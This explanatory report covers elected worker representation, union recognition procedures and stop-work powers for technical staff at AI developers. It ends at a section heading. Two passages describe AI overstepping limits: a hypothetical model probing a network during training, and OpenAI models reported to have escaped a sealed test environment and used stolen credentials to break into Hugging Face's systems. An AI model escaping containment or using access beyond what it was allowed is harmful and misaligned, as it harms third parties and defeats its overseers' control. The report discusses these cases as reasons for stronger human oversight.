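# Worker representation and stop-work powers for technical staff at AI developers

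## What elected representation and stop-work powers are

Worker representation means that a firm's workers choose colleagues to deal with management on their behalf. A stop-work power is the authority to order dangerous work to stop. In some countries, miners, builders and factory workers have long elected representatives who can halt a job. It is an open question whether this could work at AI companies, where it would apply to technical staff, meaning the researchers and engineers who build, train, test and secure the models.

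Suppose an engineer works at a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. During a training run, she sees in the logs that the model is probing parts of the network it has no reason to touch, and she thinks the run is dangerous. Her manager reads the same logs, thinks a badly configured tool explains them, and knows how much an idle cluster of chips costs per hour. At present, the manager or somebody above the manager decides whether the run continues. The engineer can argue, decline to work on it, resign or go to the press. If staff had an elected representative with a stop-work power, she could also ask the representative to halt the run before the disagreement is settled.

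No AI developer is publicly known to give an elected representative the power to stop work. Claims about how this power would operate at an AI developer therefore rely on analogies with other industries, which fit better in some respects than in others.

### Who represents staff

| Representative | Who chooses | What the representative can usually demand |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Its members; recognition covers a defined group of staff | Bargaining over pay and conditions, with a strike as the threat |
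| Works council | All staff of a workplace, union members or not | Information and consultation, and consent on some matters |
| Safety representative | Colleagues in a work group, or in some countries the union | Inspection and consultation on hazards, and in some countries a halt |
| Staff-elected board member | The workforce, in countries such as Germany | Board papers and one vote |

None of these fits the engineer's case exactly. A recognised union is one that the employer accepts, voluntarily or under a legal order, as the bargainer for a group of staff, and its power depends heavily on which subjects the bargaining covers. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking recognition, and that management argues they may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which projects they work on. A German works council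 can block some decisions, but these mostly concern how people work, such as their hours and the software that monitors them, and seldom what the firm makes. A board member may see more information than anyone else on the list but has only one vote among many, and a training run can start and finish between two board meetings.

The safety representative is the closest existing model for technical staff at AI developers. Safety representatives deal with hazards where and when they arise, and in Australia and Sweden they can order dangerous work to stop. But safety law developed around injuries to workers, from hazards such as scaffolding and mine gas. The engineer's concern is third-party harm, meaning harm to people outside the firm, and it is far from clear that the power to stop work covers it.

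### The ladder of powers

The things a representative can demand form a ladder, on which each rung takes a little more of the decision out of management's hands. In the engineer's case it would run like this:

- An information right entitles her representative to specified facts in time to act on them, such as the logs, the safety test results and the date on which the run is due to grow.
- A consultation right adds a hearing. Management must listen and give a reasoned answer before the decision is final, and may then carry on exactly as planned.
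- An improvement notice is a written demand that the firm put right a breach by a set date. The run continues in the meantime.
- A stop-work notice directs that the named work cease until the firm removes the danger or an outside authority, typically a government inspector, rules on it.
- A veto has no such end point. The work cannot go ahead without the representative's consent.

A stop-work notice is a much stronger power than an improvement notice because it shifts the burden of delay to the employer. Under the weaker powers, the run continues while people argue, so a manager who wants it finished has no reason to settle the argument quickly. Under a stop-work notice, every hour of argument costs the employer money. The notice doesn't settle who is right about the logs, so it also depends on having someone who can do that quickly. A mine has an inspector to call, but it is unclear who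 would rule on a training run.

The notice differs from other ways of stopping work, such as the right to refuse. That right belongs to an individual who reasonably believes a task is dangerous, and it covers only that person's own work, so a colleague can still do the task. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that the DeepMind organisers want a similar right, based on moral objections rather than danger. Such a right would excuse the person who objects, but it would stop a project only if many colleagues objected too.

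Stop-work authority is a company rule that lets any worker halt a task he or she thinks is unsafe. It requires no election and lets workers act faster than any representative could in some cases, but the employer can change the rule. Corporate pledges have the same weakness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

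A strike withdraws labour to force a concession, whether or not the work is dangerous. According to the autumn 2026 essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, employers in the United States may not fire people for striking over workplace conditions but may replace them during the strike, and people who strike over something unrelated to the workplace are not protected from firing either. The DeepMind organisers have also floated "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Google's Gemini model much but keep making minor updates so that nobody notices. A stop-work notice is nearly the opposite of a research strike, because it must be open and name its target.

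Training a model also differs from construction because the computation continues after the engineers stop working, at least until something breaks. A refusal or walkout would not halt it promptly, so a notice would have to bind whoever has the authority to shut the job down.

### What there is to stop

Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers on a large cluster of chips over weeks or months. The model learns first from text and other data, and later often by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Engineers can usually save a run's state and resume it, so a pause delays the run and leaves chips idle but seldom loses work. Internal deployment begins when the firm's own staff start using the model, often to write code and run experiments, before any customer sees it. Release gives outsiders access, and regulators,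 journalists and customers can all object to it. Internal deployment may not be visible outside the firm, so objections to it have to come from employees.

Testing belongs on the list as well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. During those days, a representative at OpenAI with every power on the ladder would not have known what to use them on.

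### Why staff are discussing it now

The break-in alarmed staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nine people told the New York Times that staff met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too fast. The Irish Times carried the report in September.

On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan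 they were not seeking one.

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir captured that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that compares signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic had the most signatures, 546, or about one in ten of its staff. The share was about one in thirty at OpenAI, about one in fifty at Google DeepMind, and roughly 4% across the three companies.

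The headcounts presumably include sales, legal and office staff, so the share of technical staff who signed is probably higher. thezvi thought the best-known researchers had signed at a much higher rate than the rest.

The request had support from management as well as staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories still withheld their names, even though the request was mild and some of their own bosses had signed publicly. Their reasons are unknown, but fear of consequences at work may be one.

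A petition also can't replace an election, because it records only the people who agree. The list of signatures doesn't show whether the other 96% of staff at those three companies would want a colleague to have the power to halt their work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, thought the wording far too soft. In comments that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this badly about its safety. A stop-work notice applies the same logic by making stopping the default when competent people disagree about a grave danger. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did sign, said that no single actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The logic may therefore not carry over so simply to AI, because a notice served at one company is a unilateral stop.

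OpenAI's management decided to halt some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked to a commitment in the company's own safety policy. In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, employees at several companies urged their top executives to pause development. These employees had less power than consultation would have given them, because the executives were free not to answer. The same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments, The Irish Times reported.

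### Earlier proposals

Technology workers have stopped projects before without any formal power. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the legal scholar Kate Andrias recounts how Google employees campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter and asked pointed questions at company meetings, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Lovely adds that another contractor, Palantir, then took over the work. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) treats Maven as evidence that engineers who are scarce and can easily change jobs can shape what their employers build. Reis also argues that regulation will not suffice, because governments with an interest in powerful AI companies will not restrain them reliably enough.

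Suggestions on internet forums about AI risk were more tentative. One commenter wondered whether AI labs could borrow stop-work authority from industries where an employee at any level can halt a job, and someone replied that this was a dream several steps away. A post from the GPT-4 period, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, argued for unions instead. The poster reasoned that a unionised workforce has real leverage and that a decision shared among many employees should be less reckless than one made by a few executives.

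The replies raised most of the objections that still matter. One commenter, who had talked to employees at major labs, thought they were *less* worried about safety than their managers. Another pointed out that unions serve their members, and that fossil fuel and police unions have often wanted things that society at large did not. A third answered that managers collect the gains from a powerful model while everybody bears the risk, so workers should be more cautious than managers. This argument covered only workers without stock options, which is a problem because shares are a normal part of pay for technical staff at these companies. The same commenter worried that slowing one company would give the lead to a company without a union, and proposed an association across companies and countries, modelled on the atomic scientists' federation.

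*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* addresses that worry. If OpenAI's leaders ordered a switch to a model design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike over the same design. If they said yes, neither company would need to fear that the other would go first. The essay concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still go ahead, and that such an arrangement might be only borderline legal. The plan also relies on bargaining power, which requires many people to act at once, whereas a stop-work notice requires one representative and a rule that makes the employer comply.

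### What has to hold

For that one representative to stop the engineer's training run, six conditions must hold. Staff must have *elected* the representative, with a strong enough mandate that management cannot dismiss them as a lone dissenter. The representative must be *informed*, which even management was not at OpenAI in July. They must be *able to judge* ambiguous logs that two competent people already disagree about, and *willing to act* on that judgement even though colleagues' bonuses and shares may depend on the run. The manager must *obey*, and somebody outside the firm must be able to insist on it. The representative must also go *unpunished*, or the next one will hesitate to act.

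All six conditions must hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about 26% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and the conditions are surely not independent. For example, a representative who expects to lose her job is less willing to act, and one who never sees the logs cannot judge them.

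The calculation also leaves out the effect a stop-work power has even when nobody uses it. A manager who knows that a representative can halt the run has a reason to share the logs early and to take the engineer's worry seriously before the representative issues a notice. That reason is stronger if the manager believes that the representative would act and that the company would have to stop.

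## How staff gain a recognised representative body

Staff at an AI developer can elect a colleague to speak for them, but management has no general duty to deal with that person. Once a union is recognised, the employer must bargain with it, but only on certain subjects and only for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. Neither Britain nor the United States has German-style works councils, so in both countries a union is the main route to a representative the employer must deal with.

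### The British procedure

A union in Great Britain begins by writing to the employer, naming itself and the bargaining unit it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to reply, according to *Statutory Recognition*, a Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) guide to applications made from 30 October 2026. If the employer agrees, the process ends. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the union can ask the CAC, an independent tribunal, to order recognition. If the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days to do so, which they can agree to extend. The employer can also propose that Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, help with the talks. If the union rejects that proposal, it can't take the request to the CAC.

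A panel of three decides whether to accept the application. At this stage, only 10% of the workers in the unit need to belong to the union. A CAC official checks this by comparing the union's membership list with the employer's staff list, and neither side sees the other's names. This confidentiality should help at AI companies, where many of the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did so anonymously. Workers who join the unit after the application date don't count, so the employer can't dilute the union's support by hiring.

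Until 6 April 2026, the union also had to show that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, usually with a petition. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* collects names, job titles and signatures, which Unite promises to show only to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) or Acas. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished the requirement to show likely majority support, as the CAC's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains. Ministers may also lower the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, according to Mills & Reeve's *Employment Rights Bill overview of trade unions and industrial action measures*, although the CAC's guide still gives it as 10%.

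The union and the employer usually then disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. They have 20 working days to reach agreement, and if they fail, the CAC has another ten to decide. Its main consideration must be whether the unit is compatible with effective management, but it also tries to avoid small, fragmented units. A unit containing only the people who train and test models could face objections on both grounds.

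How to treat managers is another likely source of dispute. Wiki Workers United describes one such dispute in *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went to the CAC this autumn after talks about the scope of their unit broke down over management. The union stressed that the hearing, set for 29 October, would decide who was in the unit, not whether staff should have a union. A senior researcher at an AI developer who also manages a small team would raise the same problem.

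If most workers in the unit are already union members, the CAC normally orders recognition without a vote. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. Before April 2026 the union also needed the support of 40% of the whole unit. If 500 people vote in a unit of 1,000, the union now needs 251 votes, whereas the old rule required 400. A union that only a quarter of the staff voted for may find it hard to tell the rest to stop work.

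A union that loses the ballot can't apply again for much the same unit for three years. The bar also applies if the union withdraws after the CAC has accepted its application, so applying early is risky.

The procedure can also be slow. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) covers an application that the Communication Workers Union (CWU) made on 15 May 2025 to represent staff at Apple's shop in Cambridge. The CWU is also involved at Google DeepMind.

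| Step | Time limit in working days | Date at Apple in Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| CAC accepts the application | 10 | 6 June 2025 |
| The sides agree the unit, or the CAC decides it | 20, then 10 | 26 June 2025 |
| CAC gives notice of a ballot, and the union may still withdraw | 10 | 19 September 2025 |
| Ballot closes, after the CAC appoints someone to run it | 20 | 18 March 2026 |
| CAC declares the result | None fixed | 1 June 2026 |

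The time limits add up to 70 working days, or about 14 weeks, but the CAC can extend most of them. At an Apple shop, a dispute over the union's access to staff delayed the vote, and a complaint about unfair practices, which the CAC rejected, delayed the result. All 88 eligible workers voted, and the union lost by 71 votes to 17. Shop workers' votes are a poor guide to how AI researchers would vote, but the case shows that a union can spend a year on the procedure without gaining recognition.

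Unions win recognition from the Central Arbitration Committee more often without a ballot than through one. In the year to March 2025, the committee received 63 cases, granted recognition without a ballot in 15 and held 11 ballots, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025*.

### The Google DeepMind case

Google DeepMind's London staff are further along this route than any other group at a frontier developer. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. The staff object in particular to the Israeli and US militaries' use of Google's technology. One developer told The National that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given non-answers to questions at staff meetings (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

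In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, while Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, which relies on The Guardian, dates it to April. April is more likely, because the unions had announced the result and written to Google by 5 May.

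Only existing CWU members voted in the ballot that produced the 98% figure. Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among DeepMind's employees as a whole, and Google told the magazine the same. The CWU's announcement gave the percentage but not the number of voters. People who have already joined a union will nearly always want their employer to recognise it, so the result is very weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

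The CWU and Unite unions asked Google to recognise them jointly and gave it ten working days to answer. Google refused on 19 May but offered talks through Acas. This opened the 20-day negotiating window, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained, and delayed any application to the CAC.

The talks failed. The unions applied to the CAC on 12 November, nearly six months after the refusal, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a report by WIRED, which had seen the application. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had handed the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

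The CAC had probably not yet ordered a ballot by 1 December, when Steinhorn called the union election "upcoming" and wrote that staff would vote soon. No order is publicly known. The November application asked the CAC to confirm that the unions had enough support for a ballot, and the organisers told colleagues only that they expected one in the coming months. By 1 December, just 13 working days had passed since the application. The CAC may take ten working days to accept a case, and it can't call a ballot until the sides have agreed the unit or it has decided the unit itself.

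The number of people it would cover is also uncertain. Steinhorn gives 1,200, which she also uses as the size of the whole London office. Bot Mutiny's summary, which is based on the application, gives roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles". Most reports from May give about 1,000 or "at least 1,000". The figures may differ because the proposed unit has about 1,000 people and the office has 1,200. About 1,000 is the better estimate for the unit, but the official number will come from the list that Google has to give the CAC.

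The phrase "product-focused roles" may matter more than the headcount. If the unit covers staff who turn research into products but excludes some who design and test new models, a representative elected from it would have no mandate from the staff closest to a dangerous training run.

The organisers now have to persuade colleagues who haven't joined, and a change in the law has made this easier. Since 30 October unions have had a right of access to workplaces, which lets them meet staff in person or contact them electronically before the employer has recognised any union. Google soon signed an access agreement with a third union, Prospect, which can now hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that the agreement covers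 about 7,000 staff but leaves out DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected. From January employers must also tell staff they have a right to join a union.

### What a recognised union could bargain over

The DeepMind organisers want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee the company's ethics, both of which would bear directly on decisions about dangerous work. They also want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance and to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of its AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

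Winning the ballot wouldn't by itself deliver any of this. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else the employer agrees to discuss. When Google turned the unions down in May, it specified that it had declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported. Management is right that the law doesn't require it to negotiate over which projects staff work on, but its later argument that staff may not negotiate over this slightly overstates the point, because nothing forbids such a negotiation.

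Even on pay, the employer only has to negotiate. If the sides can't agree how to bargain, the CAC sets a procedure, and a court can order the employer to follow it but not to raise pay, let alone set up an ethics body.

Recognition also brings some other rights. The employer must disclose information the union needs for bargaining, and the CAC can order disclosure if the employer resists, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The employer must also inform and, where appropriate, consult the union about large redundancies, the transfer of staff to another business and, if the union asks, health and safety. This puts a recognised union on the first two rungs of the ladder of powers for a short list of subjects. Health and safety looks like the most useful of these for somebody worried about a training run, but it is unclear whether safety law covers harm to people outside the firm.

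A voluntary agreement can go well beyond the statutory minimum. After talks that began in July, Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, agreed to let its UK staff vote in November on recognising a union. The union says the agreement would cover bonuses, redundancies, flexible working and the company's policies on generative AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Rockstar Staff to Vote on Union During GTA 6 Release Week*. These subjects still concern how the work affects staff. A clause that let a representative halt a project because of its effect on people outside the company would be a much larger concession.

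DeepMind's unions can still reach an agreement with Google while the case is before the CAC. An agreement made after a formal request would bind Google for three years, but the unions could end it at any time. The threat of an imposed result may therefore help the organisers more than the result itself, if it persuades Google to offer a wider agreement. Judging by the talks so far, Google seems unlikely to do so.

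Staff could also put pressure on management by withholding work. The DeepMind employee who spoke to The National said only that staff would discuss the "research strike" on Gemini if management ignored concerns raised through the union. Computer Weekly likewise reported that staff were considering it. Steinhorn's sources think they have unusual leverage because their skills are hard to replace and DeepMind worries about people leaving. If they're right, the research strike could win things for staff that the statutory procedure can't.

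### The American route

Staff in the United States can gain union recognition under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Supporters of a union collect signatures from at least 30% of the staff in a proposed bargaining unit and petition the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, for an election. If the union wins a majority of the votes cast, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment.

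This list is longer than the British one, but it has a similar gap. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, although it did have to bargain over the effects on staff. An AI developer would probably not have to bargain over a decision to train a particular model or sell it to a particular customer either, though a union could bargain over the decision's effects on its members' jobs.

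The Act also excludes supervisors, which is a serious problem for technical staff. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who effectively recommends such action. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, meaning people who make and carry out the employer's policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) it counted a university's full-time professors as managers, because they in effect decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted.

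A research lead who hires people, assigns their work and decides which experiments get scarce chips could fall into either category. The more say senior researchers have over what a company builds, the weaker their legal claim to a union. This is a problem for a stop-work power, because these researchers are often the best judges of whether a training run is dangerous. Excluding managers would matter less at a company where executives make nearly all the decisions about what to build.

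Researchers and engineers would probably count as professional employees under the Act, and the Board can't place professionals in a unit with other staff unless most of the professionals vote for it. Technical staff who wanted a unit of their own would therefore have a better argument than in Britain, where the CAC tries to avoid splitting up the workforce.

Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations are in a union, compared with 10% of workers in other occupations. She attributes this partly to high pay and stock options. One of the DeepMind employees she interviewed thought that American staff cared more about the danger AI poses to humanity than about military contracts, and that this concern might start its own union movement. The employee also said that some Anthropic staff were becoming more open to unionising,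 in some cases because they feared changes in corporate governance that would concentrate power.

Staff can form a union without an election, as Google employees did when they launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. They worked with the Communications Workers of America, an American union unrelated to the British CWU. The Alphabet Workers Union began with a little over 200 members and admits contractors as well as direct employees. DeepMind's US staff can also join, as a reader noted in a comment on Steinhorn's article. But because the union didn't establish majority support among Google's engineers, Google has no duty to bargain with it on their behalf.

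One small group within it did win an election. YouTube Music contractors in Texas, directly employed by the outsourcing firm Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 for the union in April 2023. The Board treated Google as their joint employer, but Google disputed this and refused to bargain. The workers lost their jobs in early 2024 when the contract ended. Google's own researchers would have a simpler case because nobody could dispute who employs them, but an employer that opposes recognition can evidently avoid bargaining even after a unanimous vote.

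### Councils that the company sets up

American law makes it risky for a company to create an elected safety council itself, even if its leaders sympathise with staff, as Dario Amodei seemed to when he signed the same statement as hundreds of his employees. The National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate or support a "labor organization", a term that covers any body in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones.

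The leading case is *Electromation* (1992). After workers complained about changes to pay and attendance rules, an Indiana manufacturer of electrical parts set up "action committees" of workers and managers to suggest solutions. Management chose the subjects, set the size of the committees and paid members for their time. The Board held that the committees were labor organizations and that the company had unlawfully dominated them, even though the firm had no union when it created them.

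An AI company's safety council might avoid this ban by dealing only with dangers to the public, which are arguably not conditions of work. It would have to keep strictly to that subject, because discussing understaffed safety teams or whistleblower protection could bring it back under the ban.

The company could also give the council the power to make decisions. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001) the Board allowed employee committees at an aluminium can factory because they exercised authority that management had delegated to them, and so weren't "dealing with" management in the sense that the Act forbids. On this reasoning, a council that could halt a training run might be legally safer than one that could only advise against it. The argument is untested at an AI developer, and it would weaken quickly if executives routinely overruled the council.

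In Britain, by contrast, a company can set up a non-independent staff association, and an existing agreement that lets it bargain can block an independent union's application for recognition. The Central Arbitration Committee ignores such an agreement if the employer made it after receiving a valid request from an independent union, provided the union applies in time. Workers can also apply to end the agreement. But an AI company that signed one before any union requested recognition could delay independent representation considerably.

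### Organising without recognition

In November 2026 Scott Alexander proposed that AI staff skip recognition. His essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, relies on the US legal protection for "concerted activity", which covers employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. He argues that two people at OpenAI could qualify by putting up a sign saying "OpenAI Safety Union", or could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. The company couldn't then dismiss them for belonging to the group or for planning demands together.

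Alexander doesn't expect AI staff to seek official majority status. That status would oblige the company to bargain, but in his view it would also restrict the union's freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. He thinks a small group could get what it wanted without that status, because top AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate if a dozen threatened to leave.

He also argues that many safety demands, such as auditing requirements, whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams, are workplace demands as well. The strongest example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, because it will automate the researchers' own jobs. This argument could attract colleagues who don't share the wider fear about AI. However, it also creates a legal risk for a council set up by the company, because the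 more AI safety counts as a condition of work, the more likely such a council is to be an illegal labor organization.

A well-meaning employer might even benefit from a staff group. Alexander points out that companies struggle to make believable promises about safety because nobody inside can enforce them. A group that threatened to investigate and complain about broken promises would make the company's promises more credible. This is also a good argument for having elected representatives and giving them powers beyond complaining.

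The legal protection doesn't extend to supervisors and managers, so a research lead who put up the sign might be easier to dismiss than a junior engineer who stood next to it. Alexander would presumably reply that scarcity protects such people better than the law does. That may be true of a few dozen famous researchers, but much less true of the engineer who reads the logs at night. That scarcity may not last either, since he thinks AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year.

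The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced in September, is the main existing effort of this kind. According to Alexander, it already supports employees interested in organising and is looking into other models. No AI developer is known to have recognised it.

An informal group of this kind could form in an afternoon, while the DeepMind organisers have taken most of two years to reach an application. But nobody has elected the group's members, and the employer doesn't have to give it information or reply to it. To get a stop-work power, it would have to persuade the company to write one into its policies or, better, into staff contracts, where management couldn't quietly remove it. It would probably have to do this while the company still needed its members too much to refuse.

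## Whether elected representation works in small firms

The biggest AI developers are no longer small, and they have plenty of people who could stand for election. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). It had fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* put OpenAI at 4,500 in March, but that figure came from unnamed sources and Reuters could not verify it.

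Some younger developers have been about a hundred times smaller. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had about 20 staff in early 2025. Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds openly available models, had about 60 in October 2025. Both have probably grown since.

A large developer can also have few staff in a particular country. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). This matters because laws on worker representation generally count the people at a workplace or in a country, not the company's worldwide staff.

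Headcount is also becoming a worse guide to what a developer can do. By August 2026, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in its research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. A 60-person laboratory with enough chips might build a model that endangers millions of people, but its staff would have the same rights to representation as staff at an ordinary firm of the same size.

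### Where the rights begin

Suppose such a laboratory has 60 employees, all at one site, and 45 of them are technical staff. The table shows what they could have in each country.

| Law | Headcount at which rights begin | What the 60-person laboratory could have | Number of representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 50 in a business or 20 at a site, as each country chooses | Information and consultation | Left to national law |
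| Germany | 5 | Works council | 5 |
| France | 11, with wider rights from 50 | Social and economic committee | 4, plus 4 substitutes |
| UK | 21 for compulsory union recognition, 50 for information and consultation | Union, or elected information and consultation representatives | No set number for a union; 2 by default for the other body |
| Sweden | 5 for a safety representative, 50 for a safety committee | Both | At least 1 safety representative |
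| Australia | None | Health and safety representatives | At least 1 per work group |
| US | No general minimum, but a bargaining unit needs 2 employees | Union | No set number |

The laboratory is big enough for some kind of representative in every country listed, but it matters who has to start the process. In France, the employer must organise elections once it has had 11 employees for 12 consecutive months. In Germany, staff have to take the initiative, and many never do.

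Who votes also matters. In Germany, all staff except senior executives elect the works council. The 45 technical staff at this laboratory could therefore outvote everyone else, but technical staff would have a much thinner majority at a company like Anthropic, where they make up 56% of the workforce. In France, engineers and managers elect their own share of the seats separately once there are at least 25 of them. In Australia, a single worker can ask for an election, and the staff and the employer then negotiate the work groups. The 45 technical staff could form one group and elect a representative.

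Britain's information and consultation rules are harder to use in a small firm, because a request needs the support of at least 15 people as well as 2% of employees. At this laboratory, 15 people is a quarter of the staff. Employees can send their request through the Central Arbitration Committee, which tells the employer how many people signed but not who they were. If the two sides can't agree on an arrangement, the default is one representative for every 50 employees or part of 50, which gives this laboratory two.

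Washington State requires most workplaces with 11 or more staff to have a safety committee with elected members, but California, where many AI developers are based, has no such rule.

A young developer can also grow so fast that most of its staff never voted for their representatives. German law requires a new works council election if, two years after the last one, the workforce has grown or shrunk by half and by at least 50 people. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026. At that pace, most of the staff two years after an election would have joined too late to vote in it.

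### How many workplaces use these rights

Most small German workplaces have no works council, although the law allows one in workplaces with at least five employees. *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025) reports results from a large annual survey of employers. The figures for 2024 include staff councils, the public-sector equivalent of works councils.

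| Employees at the workplace | Works or staff council | Informal alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 2% | 8% |
| 10–20 | 6% | 11% |
| 21–50 | 15% | 14% |
| 51–100 | 32% | 15% |
| 101–200 | 49% | 16% |
| Over 200 | 74% | 15% |

The 60-person laboratory falls in the band of 51 to 100 employees, where about a third of workplaces have a council. Informal alternatives, such as round tables and staff spokespeople, lack a council's legal rights and, as Hohendanner and Kohaut point out, are much less likely to last. Even if no workplace had both a council and an informal alternative, more than half of those in this band would have neither.

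The same survey gives little evidence that technology firms are especially unlikely to have works councils. In information and communication, 8% of workplaces with at least five employees have one, compared with 7% across the private sector. The share of employees covered is also slightly higher, 39% against 37%. The industry includes telephone companies, publishers and broadcasters, so it isn't a close match for AI developers. Still, size seems to matter much more than the kind of work. Part of the apparent effect of size may be due to age, since large firms have usually had more time to set up a council.

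Safety representatives are more common than works councils, but many of them are not elected. EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* covers more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries. In the EU, 58% of workplaces with five or more staff had a safety representative in 2024. EU-OSHA says workplace size largely drives differences in representation, but its first findings give no breakdown by size. Employers had selected the representative in 52% of cases, and employees had elected one in 38%. If those shares refer to workplaces that have a representative, as they seem to, only about 22% of all workplaces have an elected one. The answers came from whoever knew most about safety at each workplace, which will often have been a manager.

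Large firms don't always have the representation the law calls for either. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must normally give staff half the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the executives. *Bericht* (2026), from the news agency dts, describes research by the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, which found that only about 57% of the companies without an exemption did so in 2025, down from 67% in 2019. The foundation's company-law expert said that large firms increasingly use legal means to avoid the rule. An AI developer that grows past a threshold could presumably do the same.

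### Why small firms have fewer representatives

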